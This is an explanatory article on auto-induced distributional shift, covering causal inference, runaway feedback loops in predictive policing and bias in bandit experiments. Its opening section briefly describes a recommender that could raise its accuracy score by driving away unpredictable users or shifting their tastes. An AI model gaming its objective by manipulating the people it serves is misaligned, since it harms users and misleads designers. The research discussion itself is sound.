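# Auto-induced distributional shift: learning from data that one's own actions have changed

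## What it means for a learner to change its own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a machine learning system's data that the system's own predictions or actions cause. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their opening example is a website that recommends content and whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. Better predictions raise that score. So does a change in the audience: if the recommendations drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or nudge the rest towards more predictable tastes, accuracy goes up too. (The paper's experiments test which training methods lead a system to take this route.)

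Distributional shift is any change over time in the probability distribution that the data come from. Much of it has nothing to do with the learner, the program that fits a model to the data or uses them to improve its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The predictor may do badly, but the snow would have fallen without it. A shift is auto-induced if the data would have been different without the learner. This is a counterfactual claim about cause and effect, and the changed data alone are seldom enough to show whether it is true.

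Real shift is usually a mixture. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, while a triage system that predicts who needs care may alter which patients arrive and when, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the mixture into a formula. In any one period the data come from

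(1 − α) · D(θ) + α · P

where θ is the model in use, D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to that model, and P is the part that drifts for outside reasons. At α = 0 the learner causes all of the shift, and at α = 1 it causes none.

### The assumption that deployment breaks

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict outcomes from labelled examples. These examples are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another, as with repeated rolls of one die. This assumption is why accuracy on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, and why more data normally means a better model.

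Deployment can break both halves of the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed. Once people act on a model's predictions, later examples may come from a different distribution than earlier ones. They also depend partly on the model's earlier predictions, so they are not independent. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that this creates a problem for agents, which are systems that choose actions. The usual mathematical guarantees require that training and deployment data match or differ by a bounded amount. But an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can change the environment, and a stronger policy may change it more. A better agent can therefore end up further from the conditions under which its developers tested it.

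A learner can also change its own data without going through other people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarises short passages of a book and then summarises its own summaries. In each round of training, the inputs to that higher level came from a different model, so the new model had not trained on its own summaries, which it had to summarise in use. The researchers did not systematically measure the harm from this shift, but they generally found that extra training on the lowest level led to better-rated summaries one level up, so any harm at that level did not cancel the gain.

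### Covariate shift and concept shift

A model predicts an outcome y from inputs x. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the way outcomes depend on inputs, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Krueger and colleagues illustrate both with recommendation. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract users with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. This is covariate shift, because the audience changes but no individual does. Concept shift occurs when a reader who sees a fake story finds it more credible as a result and presumably takes more interest in such stories afterwards, so that the same reader responds differently to the same article. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that research on performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment influences what they predict, allows for both kinds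 of shift.

Covariate shift and concept shift cause different problems. After a covariate shift, what the model learned about each type of user is still true, but its developers now train and evaluate it only on the users who stayed. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of voice assistants in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Non-native speakers stop using the product because it recognizes their speech less accurately. New training data then come only from native speakers, and the model gets even worse for the people who left, though its average accuracy among current users may look excellent. After a concept shift, the old records describe tastes that people no longer have.

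Whether a site can tell concept shift from a change in who its users are depends on what the input x contains. Suppose the click rate on angry headlines rises among users aged 30 to 40. If the site records only age, this looks like concept shift, a change in what people of that age like. But it could equally have happened because calmer users in that age group left. The site can tell which happened only if it follows individual users over time.

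For Krueger and colleagues, auto-induced shift is good or bad depending on whether the change in the data serves the designer's goal. Their example of a welcome shift is an alarm that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the crashes do not happen, so the alarm has made its own predictions false, as its makers wanted. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, this kind of shift is the whole point, because a good agent moves itself into states where reward is high, and its data change accordingly.

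A shift can serve that goal and still mislead, however. Suppose an engineer retrains the collision alarm on its own logs. Many warnings in the logs are followed by a hard brake and no crash, so a model that treats the logs as a plain record of danger will learn to rate the most dangerous situations as safe. Whether a model can learn the right lesson from the shifted data is a separate question from whether the shift is welcome, and it depends on causation.

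### Observing and intervening

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) contains nearly everything needed. Cheryl suffers now and then from a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on her way to work, and it tends to give her a migraine. The banana itself does nothing to her head. The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them go together although neither causes the other. Cheryl is deficient on one morning in five, and the encyclopedia's probabilities give these counts over 1,000 mornings:

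| | Mornings | Migraines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient, banana | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Deficient, no banana | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Not deficient, banana | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Not deficient, no banana | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Of the 260 banana mornings, 170 involve a migraine (about 65%), compared with 90 of the other 740 (about 12%). Using these figures means conditioning on the banana, which is to treat it as an observation and therefore as evidence about whatever led to it. For a colleague who sees Cheryl arrive with a banana, 65% is the right forecast.

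This is the wrong number for Cheryl to use if she wants to know what eating a banana would do. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, so its value gives no information about them. Setting the variable to "banana" is usually written do(banana). The chance of a migraine under do(banana) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, and it is also 26% under do(no banana).

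Cheryl could also get this answer from her diary, without intervening, if she had a blood test result for each morning. Comparing deficient mornings with each other, she would find a migraine rate of 90% with or without a banana, and among the other mornings she would find 10% either way. But this works only because of the 20 mornings in the second row of the table. Had she eaten a banana on every deficient morning, she could not learn from her diary how often she gets migraines on deficient mornings without one. She needs overlap, which means that comparable cases must have received different treatments. Hernán and Robins call this condition positivity in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). They point out that an analyst can often check for overlap by counting cases, but cannot confirm from the data that the treatment and the outcome have no further, unmeasured common cause.

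*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that intervening differs from conditioning. It uses the extreme version of Cheryl's problem, in which a common cause completely fixes two variables, X and Y. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 leaves Y at its base rate. The model has no overlap. If the common cause is hidden, the theory that X causes Y would fit a learner's log of X and Y perfectly, however long the log grew.

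If Cheryl instead tosses a coin each morning to decide about the banana, she still generates her own data, but she can now read the right answer directly from them, about 26% whichever way the coin falls. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast in defining a learning agent, which can either "see", by watching another agent act and collecting observational data, or "do", by setting the action itself and collecting interventional data. A learner that acts can therefore be better placed to discover causes than one that only watches, so the trouble with self-generated data must come from something more specific than the learner having generated them.

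### Three ways to be misled

One problem is that the learner decides which cases enter its data. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender that approves loans by algorithm finds out who repays only among the people it lent to. Even if every record is correct, the data can still mislead, because the lender never sees outcomes that could contradict a wrong belief about rejected applicants. The data lack overlap, meaning that for some kinds of applicant they contain only approvals or only rejections.

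The learner's output can also change the outcome it predicts. The same lender may charge a higher interest rate to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default. A new model fitted to these loans will learn that such borrowers often default. That is true at the higher rate, but the loans don't show how often they would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a forecast that helps cause its own outcome scores well. The collision alarm has the opposite problem, because each collision it prevents makes its forecast look wrong.

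Finally, the action in the record may reflect hidden reasons that also affect the outcome, as Cheryl's banana did. Hernán and Robins imagine doctors who, unknown to the investigators, prefer to transplant hearts into nonsmokers, so that some of the benefit of not smoking is attributed to the transplant. Even if both groups include plenty of smokers and nonsmokers, the comparison fails because nobody recorded who smoked. If a program chooses its actions only from inputs that it also records, its reasons are not hidden, and an analyst can adjust for those inputs as long as there is overlap. The danger arises when someone or something else chose some of the recorded actions, such as a clinician who overrides the program after seeing the patient, a human expert whose moves a model copies, or an earlier version of the program that used an input nobody kept.

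A single system can have several of these problems at once. Pagan and colleagues note that a lending decision may affect an applicant's finances, credit score and repayment, as well as the lender's training data and the pool of people who apply next time. Han and Hu (2026), in *LLM Biases*, describe similar problems in AI recommenders that generate suggestions from a user's history. In their theoretical analysis, retraining a recommender on logs shaped by its own suggestions can concentrate its output, and niche items can disappear first. Separately, the model can put too much weight on a few past events when the real reasons for a user's choices are not observed.

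Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily solve these problems. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for an AI system that tries to learn about a user by watching the user's choices. The user picks repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. A user who overlooks one success in five will see an option that succeeds half the time as succeeding 40% of the time. A user who perceives every result correctly will see the same rate if the option's true success rate is 40%. If the second user's true success rate is 80% of the first's for every option, and both start with the same beliefs, their choices will always follow the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching, however many choices it sees.

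Intervening can help an observer detect confirmation bias, which leads a user to discount failures that contradict a strong prior belief. The observer can force a run of failures on the user's favoured option. An unbiased user will then give the option up, while a biased user is likely to stay with it. This test doesn't help with the user who overlooks one success in five, because that user notices forced failures as well as an unbiased user does. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone is still an open question.

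## Police patrols sent by crime records

Officers on patrol find crimes only where they go. A police department that uses its crime records to decide where to patrol is therefore in much the same position as the lender that learns about repayment only from the people it approved. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the problem with a model simple enough to solve exactly. (Predictive policing is the use of past crime data to forecast where crime will happen and to send officers there.)

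In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. An area with 60% of the recorded crimes gets 60% of the visits on average. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer finds crime at each area's true rate. The aim is for each area's share of visits to match its share of crime.

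### Equal crime rates

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The urn changes only when the officer discovers a crime. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the chance that the next discovery is also in A rises to 2/3. After a second discovery in A, it is 3/4. The chance that the first three discoveries are all in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, which is twice what it would be if the officer chose an area each day by tossing a coin. The chances of exactly two, one and none of the three being in A are also 1/4 each.

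After any number of discoveries, every possible split between A and B is still equally likely. A's share of the balls settles in the long run, but chance determines the level. More generally, if the urn starts with a balls for A and b balls for B, A's long-run share is a random draw from the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1). The distribution's mean is a/(a + b), A's share of the starting records, and its spread shrinks as a and b grow.

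Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, so the right share for each is 50%. With 60 old records from A and 40 from B, A's share will usually end up between 50% and 70%. With 6,000 and 4,000, it will usually stay within about one point of 60%. So a department with long records preserves the imbalance left by its past patrols rather than making it steadily larger, and new data never correct it.

### A small difference in crime rates

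Now suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the visits. The table shows the average result for an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour and, to keep the arithmetic short, is updated after every 1,000 visits.

| Round | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of new records |
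|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 492 | 508 | 49 | 56 | 53.2% |
| 3 | 486 | 514 | 49 | 57 | 53.8% |
| 4 | 481 | 519 | 48 | 57 | 54.3% |

The first round gives the right answer because the officer visits both areas equally often. From the second round on, B has both more visits and more crimes per visit, so its small lead is counted twice. Whatever the ratio of B's balls to A's, the ratio among new balls is on average 1.1 times as high. B's share of visits therefore tends to rise, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it converges to 100% with probability 1.

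It can take an extremely long time, though. On the average path from 100 balls each, B has two-thirds of the balls only after about 300,000 discovered crimes. A bigger difference in crime rates speeds this up, and so does discarding old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing every day, to imitate software that uses only recent records. This keeps the number of balls small, so each new record carries more weight. The area with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of the visits, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending the officer only there.

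In every round of the table, the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so the correct rates can be calculated from the officer's log. The urn goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by visits. Dividing would fix nearly everything, except for a smaller bias that affects averages when earlier results determine where to look next.

### Crimes that residents report

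Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues add them to the urn by giving discovered crimes a weight w_d and reported crimes a weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. Let d and r be the rates of discovered and reported crime in each area, and let A be the area where the officer discovers less. A's long-run share of the balls is then

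x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ )

where λ* is A's share of reported crime and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / w_d(d_B − d_A). If residents report crime at the true rates, λ* is the correct answer. The number κ is large when reports dominate the records or when the two discovery rates are close.

With equal weights and the same rates as before, κ = 0.105/0.005 = 21 and λ* = 10/21, so x* = 11 − √111 ≈ 0.464. B therefore gets 53.6% of the visits instead of the correct 52.4%. In Oakland, the formula gives the busier of the two areas 59.9% of the visits instead of 56.7%.

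Reports weaken the feedback without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but the remaining error of one to three points is a far smaller problem than an officer never visiting one of the areas again. A steady supply of records that doesn't depend on patrols is enough to stop the runaway feedback, at least if residents of both areas are equally willing to call the police.

### Correcting for the chance of a visit

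The paper's remedy is to throw away some of the discovered crimes. When the officer finds one, the system draws a second ball and adds the crime to the urn only if this ball has the other area's colour. Suppose the officer goes to A on 90% of days and crime is equally common in both areas. Out of 100 discoveries, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps 10% of those in A and 90% of those in B, which leaves about nine from each.

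To see why this works in general, let s be the share of visits that go to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The chance of adding an A ball on a given day is s · λ_A · (1 − s), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − s) · λ_B · s. Both include the factor s(1 − s), so new balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however unevenly patrols have been divided. The department could also keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to the chance of the visit that produced it. Horvitz and Thompson developed this method in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. If the records include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered crimes and give full weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit.

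Both methods need the probability of each visit, which the department knows because its own system set it. They also need overlap, meaning that every area must have some chance of being visited. If 99% of visits go to A and crime rates are equal, the rule discards about 98% of all discoveries, so the system still learns the right ratio, but slowly.

Ensign and colleagues then tried the filter on PredPol, a commercial program whose forecasts borrow from models of earthquake aftershocks. PredPol predicts the crime rate in an area at time t as

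λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is a constant background rate and every past crime, at time tᵢ, adds a boost that fades. In the simulation PredPol trained on the last 180 days of records and sent the officer to one of two Oakland areas in proportion to its predictions. Over 300 simulated years its predictions varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle near the correct shares. When the researchers filtered the discovered crimes first, without touching the program itself, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares, though they were still noisy.

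The filter corrects only for where officers went. If officers stop more people in one area and so record more offences per visit, the filtered records will still converge on that inflated rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded rates no longer track true ones.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that made the feedback loop in predictive policing widely known. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual drug crime, which nobody measures directly. So they combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with Oakland's demographic make-up. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts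 as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which parts of the city it would have picked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been in a targeted area at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This part of the study included no feedback, so the whole disparity came from records that police had already collected.

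In a separate run, they added the feedback loop by increasing the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent extra patrols, and including the extra crimes in the data for later days. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places grew. This loop is weaker than the one in the discovery-only urn, where no crime is recorded in areas police don't visit, because crimes in untargeted places are still recorded at the usual rate.

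*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), acknowledges that the comparison with true drug crime assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. In its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the group defends this assumption on the grounds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It also correctly points out that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, but this is because the assumed 20% increase produces the loop.

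### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed arrests from a field experiment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Each day's boxes were chosen either by the algorithm that Lum and Isaac studied or by a human crime analyst. Which map the officers received was decided at random, and they didn't know who or what had produced it.

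The racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests across each division changed little. Inside the boxes, however, arrests rose by about two-thirds to double on algorithm days:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Arrests per recorded crime, analyst | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
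| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The North Hollywood counts are adjusted for a smaller number of algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm picked places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime fell or stayed about the same. This is plausible, but if some crimes were recorded only because of the extra patrols, dividing arrests by recorded crimes would hide part of the effect.

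The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than a human analyst did, but much weaker evidence about feedback. Both maps presumably drew on the same police records, so a loop that built up over months would have affected analyst days and algorithm days alike. Brantingham and colleagues themselves note that the comparison also can't show whether arrests on both kinds of day were out of line with actual offending. There is also a conflict of interest. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview from July 2026, notes that several researchers who wrote an earlier paper on the trial's effect on crime had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler both worked on that paper.

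The Los Angeles results are consistent with the Oakland simulation because the Los Angeles forecasts used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report, while the Oakland forecasts used drug crimes, which police mostly discover. In the urn model, w_d was small in Los Angeles and large in Oakland. Brantingham and colleagues make the same distinction and write that pessimism may be justified if a system starts to use arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

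Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá with reporting rates that varied by district. Their models, which used reported crime, predicted too few hot spots where residents reported less, whatever the true amount of crime. This error can occur without feedback, and the visit-probability filter does not correct it.

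### Evidence from deployed systems and newer simulations

In the urn model, patrols find crime but don't prevent it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this assumption in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to generate its daily boxes, so officers began to receive different boxes. The software kept calculating the old ones, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they no longer saw.

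Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, against an average of 9.3. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people, with no matching fall among Black people. Jabri concludes that the loop's direction depends on which crimes go into the forecast. If patrols deter burglary, a patrolled area produces fewer burglary records and the software sends fewer officers next time, but if patrols lead to traffic stops that the software counts, it sends more. The size of the deterrent effect is far from settled, since R Street Institute also describes a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime.

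Even when the feedback loop damps itself, crime records still understate the danger, as the collision alarm's logs do. The urn's filter won't correct this, because police visits have changed the number of crimes per visit.

The most detailed recent simulation suggests that even the self-reinforcing loop is less regular than the urn implies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replayed real crime records from Baltimore over 300 days. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers detected 75% of crimes and three 87.5%. The study compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older method that maps where past crimes were densest. It ran each in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

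Patrols under PredPol became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The racial gap didn't always widen, because the real pattern of crime kept moving and sometimes drew patrols away from where they had been concentrating. Patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used data on aggravated assaults, and mostly towards White ones when it used data on all crimes. Hot spots policing, the older method that PredPol replaced, also had a feedback problem. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, although by most measures its bias grew faster.

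Semsar and colleagues still had to choose the 50% detection rate, and they treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and ignored deterrence. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, also assume a rule linking patrols to detection in their simulation of several cities. Because the rate at which patrols generate records is an input to such simulations, they can't show that the rate is right for a real city. They can show what would follow from that rate, which types of data make the effect worse, and whether a correction works when the true crime rate is known.

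The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed real PredPol predictions but could not establish whether officers had gone to the predicted places. Of the 38 police agencies in the analysis, only the one in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of data on this, according to the version of the investigation that Gizmodo published under the same title. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Plainfield officials later said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. If so, the software had no feedback loop there.

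Location data could fill part of this gap. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police* (2025) used GPS data to measure where officers spend their time, and found that they spend more of it in places with larger Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. This gives researchers a count of visits that doesn't come from crime records, though it doesn't show that software sent the officers there. A department could also choose a few patrol areas at random each day. In Ensign and colleagues' model, an officer who goes to a random area every day learns the true crime rates. But each random patrol leaves one fewer for the places where the department expects the most crime.

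## Experiments that favour the option that looks best

Dividing crimes by visits would stop the police urn's runaway feedback, but the resulting crime rates would still be slightly too low on average. The same error affects any learner that gathers more data on whatever has done well so far. Gathering data this way is a form of adaptive data collection, in which earlier results determine what the learner samples next.

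The standard model for such experiments is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The options might be web adverts, with a click as the reward, or treatments in a clinical trial, with recovery as the reward. The simplest rule, called greedy, always picks the option with the highest average reward so far. An ε-greedy rule does this most of the time but picks at random in a small fraction ε of rounds.

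Because a bandit learner chooses only on the basis of results it has recorded, its data are free of the hidden cause that misled Cheryl. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, analyse trials that send more patients to the treatment that seems to work. The probability of such a trial's record is the chance of each outcome given the treatment, multiplied by the chance of each assignment given the earlier results. The assignment chances don't depend on the treatments' unknown success rates, so the success rates that make the record most probable are the proportions of patients who recovered on each treatment. This is the same estimate as in an ordinary trial, but here it is lower on average than the true success rate.

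### The negative-bias theorem

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved this for any rule that meets two conditions:

- **Exploit.** If the rule picks an option when its average is low, it would also pick that option if its average were higher and everything else were the same, including the number of draws.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

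Under these conditions, the expected value of each option's observed average, at any round fixed in advance, is at most the option's true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the learner draws the option doesn't depend on its results. With two options, the Exploit condition alone is enough. Greedy and ε-greedy rules meet both conditions. The police officer's urn meets the first, because finding more crimes on the same number of visits makes a return visit more likely.

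The bias arises because later draws dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a mild case. Two options have the same reward distribution. The experimenter divides the first half of the draws equally, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever option has the higher average. With 400 draws, each option gets about 100 in the first half, then the leader gets another 180 and the other option 20. The early results end up as 36% of the leader's record but 83% of the other's. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each option's average is about 0.013 too low in expectation, which is small next to a sampling error of 0.06 to 0.09.

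### Three draws

Nie and colleagues also give an example small enough to work out in full. Options A and B each either succeed (1) or fail (0). The learner tries both once and gives the third draw to the one with the better result, or to A if they tie. Suppose each option succeeds half the time. The four pairs of first results are then equally likely:

| First result of A | First result of B | Third draw | Expected average of A | Expected average of B |
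|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In the top row, A has one success and one more draw worth 0.5 on average, so its expected average is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Overall, each option's expected average is 0.4375, below its true rate of 0.5.

The whole shortfall comes from the row where A fails and B succeeds. If the learner gave A the third draw there too, the expected averages in that row would be 0.25 for A and 1 for B, and both columns would average 0.5. Because the learner gives the third draw to B instead, the expected averages are 0 for A and 0.75 for B. Each is 0.25 lower in a quarter of cases, so each column falls short by 1/16.

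If A succeeds with probability a and B with probability b, the biases are −½a(1 − a)b for A and −½b(1 − b)(1 − a) for B. When both options succeed 90% of the time, A's average is about 0.04 too low and B's is less than 0.005 too low. The biases differ because the learner abandons A after a failure, which counts as 0 and is far from 0.9, but returns to B after a success, which counts as 1 and is close to 0.9.

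No successes have gone missing from the record. With success rates of one half, the learner draws A 1.75 times per experiment on average and gets 0.875 successes, which is exactly half. Someone who repeated the experiment 1,000 times and pooled all the draws of A would find a rate of about 50%. The error appears when each experiment yields its own average, because an experiment with one draw of A then counts as much as an experiment with two. Bowden and Trippa express this in a formula:

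bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / E(number of draws)

The covariance is positive when higher averages go with more draws. Here it is about 0.109, and dividing it by 1.75 gives the 1/16 again. A learner that runs only one experiment can't pool results across experiments, so it has to accept the bias or correct for it.

### How much it matters to the learner

Bowden and Trippa found the bias small in the trials they simulated, and largest for the worst treatment. Nie and colleagues chose harder conditions, with two options whose rewards had true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight draws, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29, depending on the rule. After 100 draws under the greedy rule, both averages were below their true means in 39% of runs, and both were above them in 11%.

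For the greedy rule, the bias was still −0.2 after 1,000 draws. A greedy learner can drop the better option after a bad start and never go back, so its mistaken average for that option never changes. It also loses reward, because it keeps choosing the worse option. Under ε-greedy, the bias essentially disappeared in long runs because the random picks keep adding data on every option.

Psychologists and organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that sampling an option less often when it seems inferior is enough to produce the effect, even if the learner never avoids the option altogether. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners, which start from a prior belief and update it by the rules of probability, end up underestimating an option's value. Updating correctly on each result therefore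 doesn't prevent the asymmetry.

### When choosing or stopping reverses the bias

The theorem applies to an option and a round that the analyst picked before seeing any data. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that the bias can change sign if either choice depends on the data.

A learner that keeps drawing one option until it succeeds, then stops, will overestimate that option's success rate on average. If the true rate is 0.5, it stops after one draw half the time, with an average of 1. A quarter of the time it stops after two draws, with an average of 1/2, and an eighth of the time after three, with an average of 1/3. The expected average over all cases is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. High averages come with few draws, so the covariance in the formula is negative and the bias is positive. Stopping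 after bad results biases the average downward. Bowden and Trippa describe a trial that treats 13 patients and goes on to 34 only if at least four respond. If fewer respond, no later patients can offset the poor early results, so the estimated response rate is too low on average.

Choosing which option to report has almost as large an effect in the three-draw experiment. If the learner reports only the higher of the two final averages, the expected value of that average in the four rows of the table is 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.6875 overall. The winner's rate therefore looks almost 19 points better than it is, even though the averages of A and B are each about six points too low. These two errors can occur together because the winner is A in some runs and B in others.

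Real procedures often use the data to decide which options to sample, when to stop and which option to report. For example, lil'UCB, a procedure for finding the best option, samples promising options more often, stops once one option has had many more draws than all the others together, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is always too high in expectation. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, who might take any average from a bandit as a cautious estimate and be disappointed after deployment. Their complaint about the title is fair, though the paper itself notes that the best-looking option's average is likely to be too high.

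### How slowly the bias fades under UCB1

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules protect an option from being dropped after a bad start. The best known of them, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of

average + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the learner has drawn that option. The bonus grows while the learner neglects an option, until the learner tries it again.

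In August 2026, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how large the bias is under UCB1 and related rules. They measure it in standard errors, the usual yardstick for sampling noise. If m options tie for best and their rewards have standard deviation σ, then after T rounds the expected error of each one's average is roughly

−(1 − 1/m) · σ / √(2 log T)

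standard errors. With three tied options and σ = 1, this is 0.18 standard errors below zero after 1,000 rounds and 0.13 after a million. Halving the figure for 1,000 rounds would take a trillion.

A bias of this size distorts statistical tests. Suppose an analyst tests whether one of the three tied options has a lower mean than its supplier promised, using a test that should have a false alarm rate of 5%. With σ close to 1, the actual rate is about 6.8% after 1,000 rounds of UCB1 and about 6.6% after 10,000. A test for a higher mean raises too few false alarms, and in a test for a difference in either direction the two errors cancel almost completely.

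The bias is negligible for an option that is clearly the best. UCB1 gives it nearly all the draws regardless of small fluctuations in its average, so that average behaves much as it would in an ordinary experiment. For an inferior option, the formula applies without the factor (1 − 1/m), so the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks just as slowly. But UCB1 draws such an option only about log T times, and the small sample causes much more error than the bias does. The bias matters more for tied options because it remains even though they get plenty of data. Exact ties may be unusual, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that near-ties behave the same way when the gap between the options is small compared with √(log T / T).

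A larger bonus reduces the bias by making the choice of option less sensitive to lucky and unlucky results, but it also sends more draws to inferior options. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the bonus is f/√n, regret grows in proportion to f², while the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks in proportion to 1/f. Halving the bias therefore roughly quadruples the regret.

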